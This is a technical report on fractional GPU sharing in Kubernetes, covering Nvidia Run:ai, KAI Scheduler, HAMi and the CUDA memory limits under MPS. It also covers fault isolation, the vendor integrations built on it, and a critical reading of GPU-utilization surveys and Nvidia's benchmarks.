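1. KAI chooses a GPU and writes the workload's memory limit into a setting inside the container.
2. A separate HAMi component adds the library to the container and configures Linux to load it before the user's program.
3. When the program requests GPU memory, the library receives the call first.
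4. If the request would take the program over its limit, the library refuses it. Otherwise the call goes on to CUDA.

Inside the container, Nvidia's monitoring tool `nvidia-smi` then shows only the assigned memory, not the whole GPU's.

The limit is slightly imprecise because KAI converts each request into a fraction of the GPU with two decimal places. In HAMi's example, a request for 4,096 MiB on a GPU with 15,360 MiB becomes 0.27, or 4,147 MiB. On an 80 GB GPU, limits can only change in steps of 0.8 GB.

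HAMi calls the result "hard isolation", which is too strong a term for clusters with hostile users. The library runs inside the user's own container, so a program could avoid it by reaching the driver another way. A pod can also opt out with a single annotation, so an administrator who relies on the limit has to stop users from adding that annotation.

Cozystack's *GPU Sharing with HAMi* reports that HAMi-core can limit compute as well as memory. The integration with KAI limits only memory so far, but the HAMi project plans to explore compute limits.

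### Why Nvidia moved fractions into CUDA

The HAMi project took Nvidia's decision to merge HAMi's library as evidence that HAMi's approach was the best available. Four months later, Nvidia released the GPU Fractioning Operator, which enforces limits through the CUDA driver instead.

Nvidia cites compatibility with the rest of the industry and long-term maintenance as its reasons for replacing Run:ai's own method with the CUDA version, which it calls part of its "standard" software. The change also has technical advantages. The driver handles the GPU's memory directly, so it can count allocations that outside software might miss. Any scheduler can also use a limit in the driver, while Run:ai's fractions worked only with Run:ai's scheduler. However, users then depend on Nvidia's driver to enforce the limits.

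Users will request fractions as before. Dynamic fractions have a close equivalent in CUDA, whose memory limits also come in pairs. But Razzaq describes the operator as setting a hard limit for each workload and doesn't mention guaranteed amounts.

Snapshot will replace memory swap. It frees main memory as well as GPU memory, whereas swap fills main memory with the data it moves off the GPU. But Snapshot is for idle pods, so it is less directly suited to two chatbots that both get occasional traffic. In its transition notice, Nvidia does not say what will happen to Run:ai's own time-slicing.

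### Soft and hard limits

The new mechanism builds on control groups, or cgroups, a Linux feature that measures and limits the resources used by a group of processes. Kubernetes already uses cgroups to limit each container's CPU time and main memory. CUDA 13.4 extends them to GPU memory. The limit applies to the combined use of all the processes in a container's cgroup, so a program can't get around it by starting a second process.

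Each container can have two limits on each GPU, as NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* explains:

- The soft limit is the amount the container is guaranteed. It can use more, but the extra memory is borrowed.
- The hard limit is the most it can hold. A request that would exceed it fails with an out-of-memory error, even if the GPU has plenty of free memory.

Other containers can use the memory guaranteed by a soft limit until the container with that guarantee needs it. MPS then takes the memory back by ending the work of a container that borrowed it. This works only if the soft limits on a GPU add up to no more than its memory. Leaving a margin also helps, since each MPS client needs some memory for bookkeeping.

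An administrator sets the limits with `nvidia-smi` or through NVML, Nvidia's management library. Both require special privileges, but any program can read the limits.

When a program queries CUDA for the GPU's total memory, CUDA now returns the hard limit, which it did not do under older MPS limits. In a test by the cloud provider Crusoe, each pod could use a quarter of an H200 GPU's memory, or 35,942 MiB, but `nvidia-smi` still reported the full 143,771 MiB.

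Inference engines often claim most of the memory they see, so it matters whether they see the whole GPU or only their limit. On an 80 GB GPU with a 40 GB limit, an engine that takes 90% of visible memory tries to claim 72 GB and fails if it sees the whole GPU. If it sees only the limit, it claims 36 GB and starts normally. The engine can still be terminated later if its hard limit is far above its soft limit. With a soft limit of 30 GB and a hard limit of 60 GB, the same engine claims 54 GB at startup, of which 24 GB is borrowed, and MPS may later terminate it. Services that must stay up should have equal soft and hard limits.

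### The dmem and misc backends

Linux needs a component that keeps track of the GPU memory each cgroup uses. The driver chooses between two when it loads.

The first backend, dmem, is part of the Linux kernel from version 6.14, and the kernel itself rejects requests above the hard limit. The second, misc, is for kernels without dmem, such as the 6.8 kernel that Ubuntu 24.04 originally came with. With misc, the driver does the accounting. Both require cgroups version 2.

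The dmem and misc controllers treat nested groups differently. Linux arranges cgroups in a tree, and on a Kubernetes node all the pods are in branches below one parent. Under dmem, a container's guarantee counts only if every group above it reserves at least as much, so the driver adds each container's soft limit to the groups above. Under misc, limits do not add up this way, and a cap on a parent group doesn't restrict a container that has its own limit.

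NVIDIA calls misc, the older backend, the "most reliable today" among its suggestions for machines where independent workloads share a parent group, as they do on Kubernetes. On a recent kernel, an administrator can turn off the newer backend, dmem, with a startup option, and the driver then uses misc.

### Eviction on an 80 GB GPU

Suppose workloads A, B and C are MPS clients on one 80 GB GPU. Their soft limits add up to 80 GB. They hold 75 GB between them, so 5 GB is free, and C requests 10 GB more.

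| Workload | Soft limit | Hard limit | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 GB | 60 GB | 50 GB | 0 GB |
| B | 30 GB | 60 GB | 20 GB | 20 GB |
| C | 20 GB | 40 GB | 5 GB | 15 GB |
| Free | | | 5 GB | 45 GB |

MPS resolves this in five steps:

1. When A grew past 30 GB, the MPS server marked it as a candidate for eviction. A kept running, because MPS does nothing more until another workload needs the memory.
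2. C's request doesn't fit in the free 5 GB. Since C is within its soft limit, the CUDA driver asks the MPS server to evict another client and makes C wait.
3. The server looks for a client above its soft limit. B holds 20 GB of its guaranteed 30 GB, so the server terminates A.
4. The driver retries C's request, pausing between attempts if necessary. With 55 GB now free, the request succeeds and C holds 15 GB.
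5. The next time A's program calls CUDA, it gets an error saying that MPS has terminated it.

C was short by only 5 GB, but A lost all 50 GB, including the 30 GB within its guarantee, because MPS cannot take back just the borrowed memory. A's program can't continue after the error, so it has to exit and restart, from its last checkpoint if it is a training job. The GPU now has room for it to restart.

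If A had requested the 10 GB instead, it would have received an out-of-memory error. The request would have brought A exactly to its hard limit of 60 GB, but only 5 GB was free, and MPS would not have evicted another workload because A was already above its soft limit. A request for 15 GB would have failed even on an otherwise empty GPU because it would have taken A over its hard limit.

If both A and B were above their soft limits, MPS would have to choose between them. NVIDIA's description includes no rule for this choice, so the largest borrower may not go first.

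### What the GPU Fractioning Operator adds

CUDA 13.4 can limit a cgroup's memory, but it doesn't take pods or Kubernetes requests into account, so someone has to find the right cgroup for each container and set its limits. This is easy to get wrong because a container's cgroup doesn't exist until the container starts. NVIDIA warns that a limit set earlier on the parent cgroup may not apply to the container, in which case the program inside can use the whole GPU.

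The GPU Fractioning Operator brings these CUDA limits to Kubernetes, so users can request a fraction of a GPU without managing cgroups. Razzaq reports that it also provides metrics for each pod. Ordinary monitoring tools attribute all the activity of MPS clients to the MPS server, so without per-pod metrics an administrator could see that a GPU was busy but not which team was using it.

The scheduler still has to choose the GPU. If it assigns three workloads, each guaranteed 40 GB, to one 80 GB GPU, the driver can enforce their limits but can't provide the 120 GB they were guaranteed.

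Kubernetes users can also get MPS through Nvidia's DRA driver. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* gives an example in which two containers in a pod share a GPU, each with at most 10 GiB of memory and 50% of the threads. The driver starts an MPS control program for the claim and removes it when the claim ends. These caps are fixed, and containers are not guaranteed a minimum amount and cannot borrow unused capacity. The feature is still in alpha and off by default.

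### Compute needs its own limits

A memory limit does not restrict compute. If B keeps every SM busy while holding 20 GB, it can severely slow A and C without coming near its memory limit.

MPS version 3, which came with CUDA 13.4, lets an administrator reserve a group of SMs for particular clients, in addition to capping threads. According to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Interface*, the administrator must reserve the SMs before any clients use the GPU, so this suits a stable set of services better than notebooks that start and stop. The older version of MPS remains the default, so administrators have to select version 3.

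Clients of one MPS server can belong to different namespaces, each with its own memory limit, thread cap and priority (NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Namespaces*). An administrator could put an inference service in one namespace and batch jobs in another, and give the batch jobs a lower thread cap.

CUDA 13.5, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 4 November, makes reserved SMs less wasteful. A group of clients can borrow SMs beyond its own and lend out its SMs while it has no clients. MPS takes back borrowed SMs before reassigning them. The same release lets administrators give some MPS servers longer turns on the GPU than others.

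Reserving SMs for a program still doesn't guarantee its speed, because clients share the connection to GPU memory. A program that constantly reads large amounts of data can slow another that uses different SMs. According to Kubernetes, MPS offers no hard guarantee of throughput. Anderson, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of North Carolina, reports that a tool called nvtaskset enforces compute partitions more strictly and divides the GPU more finely than MPS or MIG, without changes to the programs or the driver.

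### Gaps in the memory limits

The new soft and hard limits do not work on MIG partitions, so an organization can't use MIG to separate two departments on one GPU and then use the limits to share each partition among that department's notebooks.

They also miss managed memory, which lets CUDA move a program's data between the GPU and main memory automatically. NVIDIA states that the feature accounts for all GPU memory, but lists managed memory as an exception. Linux counts the data only while it is in main memory, so a program could fill much of the GPU without reaching its limit. Another container might then get an out-of-memory error even though every container appears to be within its guarantee.

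With dmem, deleted containers can leave reservations behind. Suppose three containers have soft limits of 30, 30 and 20 GB, so the group above them reserves 80 GB. If one of the 30 GB containers crashes, its cgroup disappears, but the driver doesn't reduce the parent's reservation, which stays at 80 GB. When Kubernetes starts a replacement, the driver adds another 30 GB. The reservation is now 110 GB on an 80 GB GPU, although the running containers' soft limits still total 80 GB. The error grows with each further crash.

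Setting a container's soft limit to zero before deleting it avoids the problem, but nobody can do that before a crash. NVIDIA also suggests giving each workload a separate tree of cgroups, resetting the top group's reservation to zero after every change, or using misc. On a Kubernetes cluster where containers start and stop all day, misc is probably the simplest choice.

### Faults that spread between workloads

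MPS clients cannot read each other's memory, but if one causes a fatal GPU fault, such as by using an invalid memory address, every client on that GPU receives the error and has to exit. According to NVIDIA, the error doesn't identify the client that caused it, although the MPS server's log does for memory faults. The server accepts no new clients on the affected GPUs until all the existing ones have exited.

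A fault can spread to workloads on other GPUs. Suppose a notebook runs on GPU 0, a training job runs on GPUs 0 and 1, and an inference service runs on GPU 1. A fatal fault in the notebook stops the training job, which shares GPU 0 with it, and also the inference service, which shares GPU 1 with the training job. A workload on GPU 2 keeps running. Jobs that use half of each of eight GPUs therefore increase the damage that one faulty notebook can do.

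If an MPS client exits while its work is still running on the GPU, the MPS server and the other clients may hang or produce corrupted results. This matters on a cluster with KAI because its consolidate, reclaim and preempt actions all stop running pods. Kubernetes asks a program to exit and kills it if it takes too long. A well-written program finishes its GPU work and exits in time. If a program doesn't, MPS should terminate it before Kubernetes kills it, because termination by MPS is safe for the other clients.

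MPS can still be useful despite these problems. A team running five stable inference models may accept a rare shared crash in return for using one GPU instead of five. It would be more reluctant to put experimental code on the same GPU, because that code is more likely to cause faults.

### Tenants who do not trust each other

MPS as a whole does not provide the "strict resource isolation" that Nvidia promises for every process in its announcement of CUDA 13.4, *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*. The phrase fairly describes the hard memory limit for ordinary programs, but a malicious customer could deliberately cause a fault that crashes every other customer's programs on the GPU, then do it again as soon as the server recovers. A customer could also slow the others by keeping the GPU busy.

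An MPS server also normally accepts clients from only one Linux user. It has a mode for several users, but NVIDIA says this mode gives up isolation between them. Google Cloud and Kubernetes both describe MPS as a tool for cooperating workloads. When Run:ai's new fractions run under MPS, they likewise suit colleagues who share a GPU and can sort out a crash among themselves.

Tenants who don't trust each other should have whole GPUs or at least separate MIG partitions. MIG prevents one tenant from taking another's compute or memory, and it keeps a fault in one partition from affecting the others. But containers on the same node still share a Linux kernel and a GPU driver, and a security flaw in either could let one tenant reach another's workloads. A cloud provider that rents GPUs to the public would normally put each customer in a separate virtual machine as well.

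A company can combine these approaches by using different node pools. It might offer outside customers MIG partitions or whole GPUs in one pool, and run its own researchers' notebooks on GPU fractions in another.

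## What other companies have built with it

On 15 October 2026, two days after Nvidia published Run:ai, Zesty (2026) launched Automated Fractional GPUs. Zesty sells software that makes Kubernetes clusters run more efficiently. The product automatically decides how much of a GPU each workload should get and changes the amount as the workload's needs change. Nvidia leaves this task to users.

Zesty and a similar vendor, Kubex, add automation on top of Nvidia's software. OpenNebula offers the whole Run:ai platform as part of its cloud software, while Rafay lets customers install a single component, KAI Scheduler.

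### Choosing the size of a fraction

Nvidia's software enforces the limit a user requests, but someone has to choose it. Nvidia gives the example of a department with 16 H100 GPUs and 32 researchers, where an administrator plans for half a GPU per researcher. Everyone gets access, but half of an 80 GB GPU is too much for a notebook that needs 10 GB and too little for a model that needs 60 GB.

A program runs out of memory if its fraction is too small and wastes memory if its fraction is too large. Kubex calls fixed fractions "often just educated guesses" and says teams tend to reserve too much to be safe.

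Inference services are especially hard to size because the memory they need can change during the day. Besides the model's weights, a language model service stores data about each conversation in progress. Suppose three services each need 20 GB when quiet and 36 GB at their busiest. Reserving enough memory for all three peaks takes 108 GB, or two 80 GB GPUs. If the services peak at different times, they need only 36 + 20 + 20 = 76 GB at once and fit on one GPU.

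CUDA's soft and hard limits partly achieve this. With a soft limit of 20 GB and a hard limit of 36 GB, each service could borrow memory when its demand peaked. But if a second service became busy at the same time, it could borrow only the remaining 4 GB before getting an out-of-memory error. To prevent the error, a person or program would have to notice the rising demand and move one of the services to another GPU.

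### What Zesty automates

Zesty says its product supports "CUDA-native GPU fractioning", meaning the memory limits built into CUDA 13.4. It calls the product an "autonomous capability" that works continuously, which suggests it adjusts fractions while workloads run rather than only recommending a size at deployment.

CUDA 13.4 lets a program with the right privileges change the limits on a running container. However, an inference engine that claims most of its memory limit at startup holds that memory whether it is busy or idle, so a tool that measures only the total cannot determine how much the engine needs. If the tool raises the limit from 40 GB to 60 GB, the engine may have to restart before it can use the extra memory. The scheduler must also be updated, because if it still counts 40 GB for that workload, it may assign too much other work to the same GPU.

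A product like Zesty's could set the limits through Nvidia's GPU Fractioning Operator or directly through the driver. Zesty names the CUDA feature in its headline and links the launch to the Run:ai release, which fits either approach. A customer who leaves Zesty could keep using the operator, which is open source, and set fractions by hand. If Zesty's own software set the limits, the customer would need to replace that part too.

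Zesty presented the product as already launched, and did so again in November. By then, ahead of Amazon's re:Invent cloud conference, Zesty (2026) was promoting a platform that covered both ordinary compute and GPUs.

Smaller GPU fractions don't always mean a smaller bill. Suppose ten services each have half a GPU and fill five GPUs. If a tool cuts each fraction to 0.3, the total falls by 40%, from five GPUs to three. But only three of these services fit on one GPU, so the ten need four GPUs, and the customer saves 20%. Even then, the customer has to move the services onto four GPUs and either turn off the fifth or find other work for it. A buyer therefore needs to know how many whole GPUs a product frees.

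### Kubex's automation for KAI Scheduler

Kubex launched a similar product on 24 June, almost four months before Nvidia released the full platform (Kubex, 2026). It works with KAI Scheduler, which was already open source. According to Kubex, KAI assigns fractions of a GPU, and HAMi-core, a library that intercepts requests for GPU memory, enforces them. This combination does not need the memory limits in CUDA 13.4.

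Kubex considers the product especially useful for inference on T4, L4 and A10 GPUs. These GPUs do not support MIG, so their owners cannot divide them in hardware.

The product starts by measuring each workload. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a standard tool for collecting GPU metrics, reports on the GPU as a whole. If two services share a GPU that is 60% busy, an administrator can't tell from that number whether both are moderately busy or one is idle. Kubex supplies its own exporter, which shows how much compute and memory each workload uses relative to its fraction of the GPU. Kubex also tracks how much of the vLLM inference engine's cache is in use, so it can free memory that vLLM reserved but never used.

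Kubex can then raise a workload's requested fraction as soon as the workload gets close to its allocation, but it lowers the fraction only after use has stayed low for a sustained period. The delay makes sense for inference because a service that loses memory just before a burst of traffic may fail, while keeping too much memory for another hour only wastes some capacity.

Kubex can also move pods between nodes and look for underused nodes whose workloads would fit elsewhere. KAI consolidates workloads too, but only to make room for one that is waiting. Kubex can look for underused nodes at any time, including when the queue is empty and the aim is to turn off a node. However, when an inference service moves, its model has to load again on the new node. A service with a single replica goes offline in the meantime unless the new replica starts before the old one stops.

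Users still choose which workloads take part, how aggressively Kubex may change their allocations, and what level of utilization triggers a change. A team can apply one policy to many services, which is less work than choosing and revising a GPU fraction for each one. Kubex recommends starting with a few services and expanding after checking the results.

Kubex also promises protection from "noisy neighbors", workloads that slow others on the same GPU. It acknowledges in a presentation that "a scheduled fraction is not an enforced fraction" (Kubex), and it advertises HAMi-core as isolating both memory and compute. But KAI's built-in integration with HAMi-core limits only memory so far. If a customer relies on that integration, one service could still slow another, and Kubex would have to respond by changing allocations or moving a pod.

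To show the need for its product, Kubex cites its analysis of one Kubernetes inference environment with hundreds of GPUs. At any given hour, roughly one container in five was using all of its GPU capacity, and most were using less than half. The finding is plausible, but it comes from a single environment chosen by the company selling the product. Kubex's launch post refers to containers' "full GPU capacity", but its press release refers to their "full GPU allocation", and these are different amounts for a container that holds only part of a GPU. The analysis describes waste before automation, and the launch post gives no figures for how much the product saved.

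### The eight partners Nvidia named

NVIDIA named eight companies in its October announcement: Crusoe, Mirantis, Nebius, OpenNebula Systems, Rafay, Saturn Cloud, Spectro Cloud and vCluster. An AI-generated summary at the top of the announcement says they "are integrating" the open-source platform into their offerings. 杨 (2026), in *英伟达开源Run:ai平台，纳入 DSX AI Factory，AI 算力编排与 GPU 调度下沉到社区*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, went further and said that all eight had already done so. Nvidia's wording is the safer guide, since the partners have reached different stages:

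- **OpenNebula** says it has integrated the whole open-source platform into its cloud software.
- **Mirantis** worked with the whole platform before it was open source. Mirantis uses its k0rdent AI product to automate the deployment of Run:ai for cloud providers and companies with their own AI infrastructure.
- **Rafay** already offers one component. Rafay's *GPU Sharing* tells customers that they can install KAI Scheduler from the catalog in Rafay's platform and use it to assign fractions of a GPU.
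- **vCluster** also has experience with KAI Scheduler. Its software creates virtual Kubernetes clusters inside a real one, so that each team can have its own. vCluster's *GPU Enabled Platforms on Kubernetes* includes a demonstration in which the reader installs KAI, creates a virtual cluster that works with it, and runs a language model application on a fraction of a GPU.
- **Nebius**, a cloud provider, hosted tests of Run:ai's earlier GPU fractions. NVIDIA ran them on a Nebius cluster with 32 B200 GPUs, so the platform has run on Nebius's infrastructure, though with the sharing method that Nvidia is now replacing.
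- **Crusoe**, another cloud provider, is integrating the platform, according to Nvidia.
- **Saturn Cloud** and **Spectro Cloud** are also integrating Run:ai, according to Nvidia. The two already work together. In June, Saturn Cloud (2026) announced an integration that brings its AI platform to Kubernetes clusters managed with Spectro Cloud's Palette.

Mirantis, Rafay, vCluster and Nebius did their work with Run:ai before the October release, so they know the software, but a customer can't assume that they already ship the new open-source version. Saturn Cloud and Spectro Cloud both plan to include Run:ai, so a customer who buys both should ask which of them will install and update it.

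A partner that offers the whole platform has to build or package about 50 services, test each new version and help customers when an upgrade fails. In return, it can sell a complete product with a web interface, quotas and monitoring. A partner that offers only KAI has less to maintain, but it must provide its own tools for submitting workloads and managing teams or leave customers to use Kubernetes directly.

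### How OpenNebula uses Run:ai

OpenNebula, which makes open-source software for building and running clouds, has the most fully documented integration of the eight. *OpenNebula Integrates Open Source NVIDIA Run:ai for NVIDIA DSX AI Factory Operations* (Llorente, 2026) announced it on the day Nvidia published the code, so OpenNebula must have started work earlier.

OpenNebula deploys and operates Run:ai through OneKS, its Kubernetes service. Run:ai manages the AI workloads and allocates the GPUs. OpenNebula handles the layers underneath, including machines, networks and storage. It also manages identity and monitoring, and keeps customers separate from one another.

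Suppose a regional cloud provider has eight nodes with eight GPUs each, and a hospital and a university each rent four of the nodes. The provider could set up the service as follows:

1. It uses OpenNebula to give each customer its own machines, network and storage.
2. OneKS creates a Kubernetes cluster for each customer and installs Run:ai.
3. The university's administrator creates a project for each research group and divides the 32 GPUs among them.
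4. A researcher submits a training job to Run:ai, and KAI Scheduler chooses the nodes and GPUs.

In this arrangement, OpenNebula keeps the hospital and the university apart, which Run:ai's GPU fractions could not do safely on their own. University researchers can still share GPUs with each other.

The drawback is that KAI can lend GPUs only within a cluster. If the university's GPUs are idle during the summer, the hospital can't use them unless the provider moves a node from one cluster to the other, which is slower than letting KAI reassign a GPU. Putting both customers in one cluster would let KAI lend GPUs between them, but they would then depend on Kubernetes and Run:ai to keep them separate.

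The provider also has to manage users in two systems. OpenNebula controls access to the cloud, while Run:ai has its own roles and projects. If a researcher leaves the university, the provider needs to withdraw their access in both. Shared single sign-on can help with this, but an administrator still has to decide which Run:ai project each person belongs to.

Customers who don't need the full platform can follow OpenNebula's guide to installing KAI Scheduler alone, which spares them from running Run:ai's control plane.

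OpenNebula has also been building a wider business around Nvidia's hardware. It completed Nvidia's AI Cloud-Ready validation two weeks before the Run:ai release (Montero, 2026, *Inside OpenNebula's NVIDIA AI Cloud Ready Validated Architecture*). It then gave four live demonstrations at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin (Milla de Leon, 2026, *From NVIDIA Validation to Delivering AI Factories*). The validation and demonstrations support the idea that OpenNebula can manage large GPU installations, but neither is a report from a customer who has used its Run:ai integration in production.

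### Adoption outside the partner list

Outside interest is clearest in the components that Nvidia opened first. HAMi's developers contributed memory limits to KAI Scheduler. Microsoft helped add Azure storage support to Model Streamer, and the vLLM and SGLang inference engines support the streamer.

There is less evidence about ordinary users. ZenML, which makes software for managing machine learning projects, tried both KAI and Run:ai and asked some of its customers which they used and why. It found the answers "surprisingly consistent". These customers are not representative, because they all use one vendor and already run GPU workloads. Both products are now free, but at the time of the comparison ZenML's customers were choosing between a free scheduler (KAI) and a paid commercial platform (Run:ai).

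The full platform had been public for less than eight weeks by early December 2026. Large organizations often take longer than that to test software that controls an entire cluster, so a shortage of named users would not mean much. Better evidence will come from companies that run the open-source version in production for several months, and from outside developers whose changes Nvidia accepts into the main repository.

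## What measurements show about idle GPUs and the gains from sharing

Sellers of GPU-sharing software often point to how many GPUs sit idle, and Smith cites two such figures in an account of the Run:ai release. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting Kubernetes costs, found that average GPU utilization was about 5%. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that 86% of companies running their own GPUs use half their capacity or less.

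### Cast AI's 5%

Cast AI measured Kubernetes clusters on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with GPU data up to April 2026. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, reports a sample of 23,000 clusters, though only those with GPUs can count toward the 5% figure. Cast AI collected the data before the organizations turned on its automation. Companies that look for a cost-cutting tool probably waste more than average. Cast AI also sells automated GPU sharing, so it benefits from a low number.

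An average across clusters also depends on how much weight each cluster gets. Cast AI mentions one cluster of 136 H200 GPUs that sustained 49% utilization. Suppose nine other clusters have two GPUs each and run at 1%. Average utilization is then about 6% if every cluster counts equally and 43% if every GPU does.

Cast AI calculates that organizations have about 20 times the GPU capacity their workloads consume at any given moment. They couldn't give up 19 of every 20 GPUs, though, because capacity that is idle at one moment may be needed at another. An inference service that is busy for 72 minutes a day has a utilization of 5%, but it still needs a GPU for those 72 minutes. Cast AI also found that GPU use swings widely within each day, which suggests that companies size their capacity for peak demand.

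Scarcity is another reason GPUs sit idle. Amazon raised the price of reserved H200 capacity by 15% in January 2026, and Cast AI's president, Laurent Gil, writes that companies hold on to GPUs because they might not get them back. *Stop wasting GPU allocation in Kubernetes with GPU-pruner* (Uddin, 2026) describes administrators seeing pods hold GPUs for days while Nvidia's monitoring software shows almost no activity for hours.

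Cast AI's report also uses "utilization" in a second sense. According to the report, utilization on one customer's cluster rose from about 100% to between 200% and 300% after automated sharing began. No GPU can be busy more than 100% of the time, so this figure is probably the number of GPUs that workloads requested divided by the number of physical GPUs. That measure would count a GPU as 100% utilized even if the only workload on it was an idle notebook.

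### VentureBeat's 86%

VentureBeat surveyed 107 people at organizations with more than 100 employees in June 2026 and published the results in July. Most respondents (86%) reported using half or less of their GPU capacity: 15% reported using under 10%, 34% reported 10–25% and 37% reported 26–50%.

But 14 respondents chose more than one answer, so the sum counts some of them twice. VentureBeat's full report, *The AI compute gap*, gives the correct count of 83 out of the 100 respondents whose organizations operate GPUs. The 86% comes from the headline of VentureBeat's shorter article, *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*, and later coverage repeated it.

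The survey's method matters more than the three-point difference. Respondents volunteered and reported their own utilization, and 8% said their organization doesn't measure it at all. Most work at midsize companies. Only 6% said they run GPU clusters on their own premises or in rented data center space, so many of the "own" GPUs must be rented from cloud providers. VentureBeat doesn't sell GPU software, but it runs the conference where it released the reports.

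Later surveys gave similar results. In September, 81% of enterprises running AI in production said their GPUs sit idle at least half the time, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* reports that 79% of the 385 respondents to the July to September surveys gave that answer. The June result was therefore not a one-off, though repeating a survey doesn't correct for self-selection or guesswork.

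机器之心 also describes a cause of idleness that better scheduling can't fix. Many companies bought GPUs during the shortage, but their staff prefer proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run on hardware the companies don't own. Among companies that have idle GPUs and plan to adopt a new platform, 90% were considering public clouds and model providers, and only 8% were considering clusters of their own. If a company like this moves three idle notebooks onto one GPU, it frees two GPUs that its staff have no use for, so it saves money only if it can return or resell them.

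### Why the figures differ so widely

One GPU can have several utilization figures at once. Suppose an inference service holds a GPU all day, uses it 20% of the time and reaches a quarter of the chip's top speed when it does. The GPU is 100% allocated and 20% busy, and it does 5% of the arithmetic it could do.

Developers of large models often quote that last measure, called model FLOPs utilization. Citing a person who saw an internal memo, The Information reported that it was about 11% at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. The figure falls when GPUs wait for data from memory or from other GPUs, even while a training job occupies them completely, so 11% doesn't mean that 89% of the GPUs were free for someone else.

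The peer-reviewed *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, more than 80% of the GPUs in two Meta research clusters were allocated to jobs over 11 months. Those clusters had a steady supply of jobs, which many of the companies in VentureBeat's surveys lacked.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
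|---|---|---|
| Cast AI | Measured GPU use in cloud Kubernetes clusters | 5% on average |
| VentureBeat, June | Respondents' own figures for capacity used | 83 of 100 at half or less |
| VentureBeat, September | Respondents' own figures for idle time | 81% idle at least half the time |
| The Information | Share of peak arithmetic at xAI | About 11% |
| Kokolis and colleagues | GPUs occupied by jobs at Meta | More than 80% |

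To know what it could gain from sharing GPUs, an organization needs its own data on the memory and compute each workload uses, including the peaks. It can't determine from an industry average whether two of its services would fit on one GPU.

### The benchmark by Nvidia and Nebius

Nvidia and the cloud provider Nebius tested how many users a cluster can serve when language models get only part of a GPU. Baruo (2026), in *NVIDIA Run:ai GPU Fractioning Delivers 77% Throughput at Half Allocation*, dates the results to 18 February 2026. Both companies stood to gain from good results, since Nvidia was selling Run:ai licenses and Nebius offers the platform in its cloud.

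NVIDIA used 64 H100 NVL GPUs in its own cluster, and Nebius supplied 32 of the newer B200 GPUs. They tested four models: Llama 3.1 8B, which needs about 16 GB of memory, Phi-4-Mini (8 GB), Qwen3-14B (28 GB) and a small Qwen model for document search (1.5 GB). A load-testing tool simulated users sending requests. The main limit was that the time to first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer starts to appear, had to stay under one second. The benchmark's "GPU utilization" is the percentage of memory in use, so a higher figure does not mean the processors did more work.

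The table shows the results on all 64 H100 GPUs. Every model is Llama 3.1 8B, except in the last row, where each GPU also ran a DeepSeek model of the same size.

| Setup | Concurrent users | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU, Kubernetes without Run:ai | 9,934 | |
| Whole GPU, Run:ai | 10,200 | 198,680 |
| Half a GPU, Run:ai | 8,768 | 152,694 |
| Two models, half a GPU each, Run:ai | 17,792 | |

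The small gap between the top two rows supports Nvidia's conclusion that Run:ai's scheduler doesn't slow inference down.

Nvidia's headline result is that half a GPU supports 86% of the users and delivers 77% of the throughput of a whole one. The figure in the last row is almost exactly twice 8,768, so the half-GPU setup probably put one copy of the model on each GPU and left the other half empty. Since fractions limit only memory, that copy could have used all of the GPU's processors. In that case, the 86% shows that an 8B model can manage with less memory, but not how it performs when it shares the GPU with another busy workload.

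Nvidia says the number of users in the two-model test doubled compared with one model per GPU. The increase over the 9,934 users without Run:ai is 79%, which is still large. But performance suffered once the test used more than half of the cluster. Nvidia writes that the time to first token "dropped by 3x" at full scale. The phrase appears in a passage about performance losses, so it presumably means that users waited three times as long. Nvidia doesn't say whether the wait was still under a second.

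NVIDIA states in its separate guide to consolidating GPU workloads that language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters need dedicated compute to keep that wait short. This advice is hard to reconcile with putting two 8B models on one GPU, unless a longer wait is acceptable.

### More users, but slower answers

On the 32 B200 GPUs, Phi-4-Mini served more users as the fractions got smaller, probably because several copies ran on each GPU. The last column is throughput divided by users, on the assumption that both figures come from the same runs.

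| GPU per copy | Concurrent users | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 7,100 | 456,295 | 64 |
| Half | 11,000 | 458,138 | 42 |
| Quarter | 12,200 | 389,197 | 32 |

With quarter GPUs, the cluster served 72% more users but produced 15% fewer tokens, so each user's answer arrived at about half the speed. That may be fine for a chatbot, because 32 tokens per second is faster than most people read. It would be worse for a coding agent, which has to finish one long answer before it can start the next step. (Nvidia's text credits the quarter-GPU setup with about 450,000 tokens per second, but its chart shows 389,197.)

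Nebius also put three different models on each GPU. Llama got half, Phi-4-Mini a quarter and the document-search model an eighth. On 32 GPUs, this mix served 9,190 users and produced 354,312 tokens per second, compared with 3,000 users and 200,979 tokens per second for Llama alone.

Nvidia describes this as nearly three times as many users, but the total counts someone searching documents with a tiny model the same as someone chatting with Llama. A better baseline would be the same three models on separate GPUs. The Llama baseline works out to 94 users per B200, fewer than the 159 that the older H100 handled, so the two tests probably used different requests or limits. The mix's throughput also rose 14-fold from one GPU to eight, which is hard to reconcile with the near-linear scaling Nvidia reports.

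In a test of automatic scaling, Nebius set Run:ai to add copies of Llama when more than 50 people were using it at once. The service grew from one copy to 16 with very few errors and no spikes in waiting time. Nvidia reports no results for Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models it lists and the one that would have been hardest to fit into a fraction of a GPU.

### Three inference services on half as many GPUs

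Nvidia ran another set of tests with NIM, its line of ready-packaged inference services. It started with three models on three H100 GPUs, then used Run:ai to fit them into about 1.5 GPUs under the same load. Blockchain News covered the tests alongside other news from late February 2026.

| Model | Own GPU, tokens per second | Shared GPUs, tokens per second | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (long prompts) | 834 | 834 | 100% |
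| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 614 | 582 | 95% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2-VL (short prompts) | 723 | 658 | 91% |

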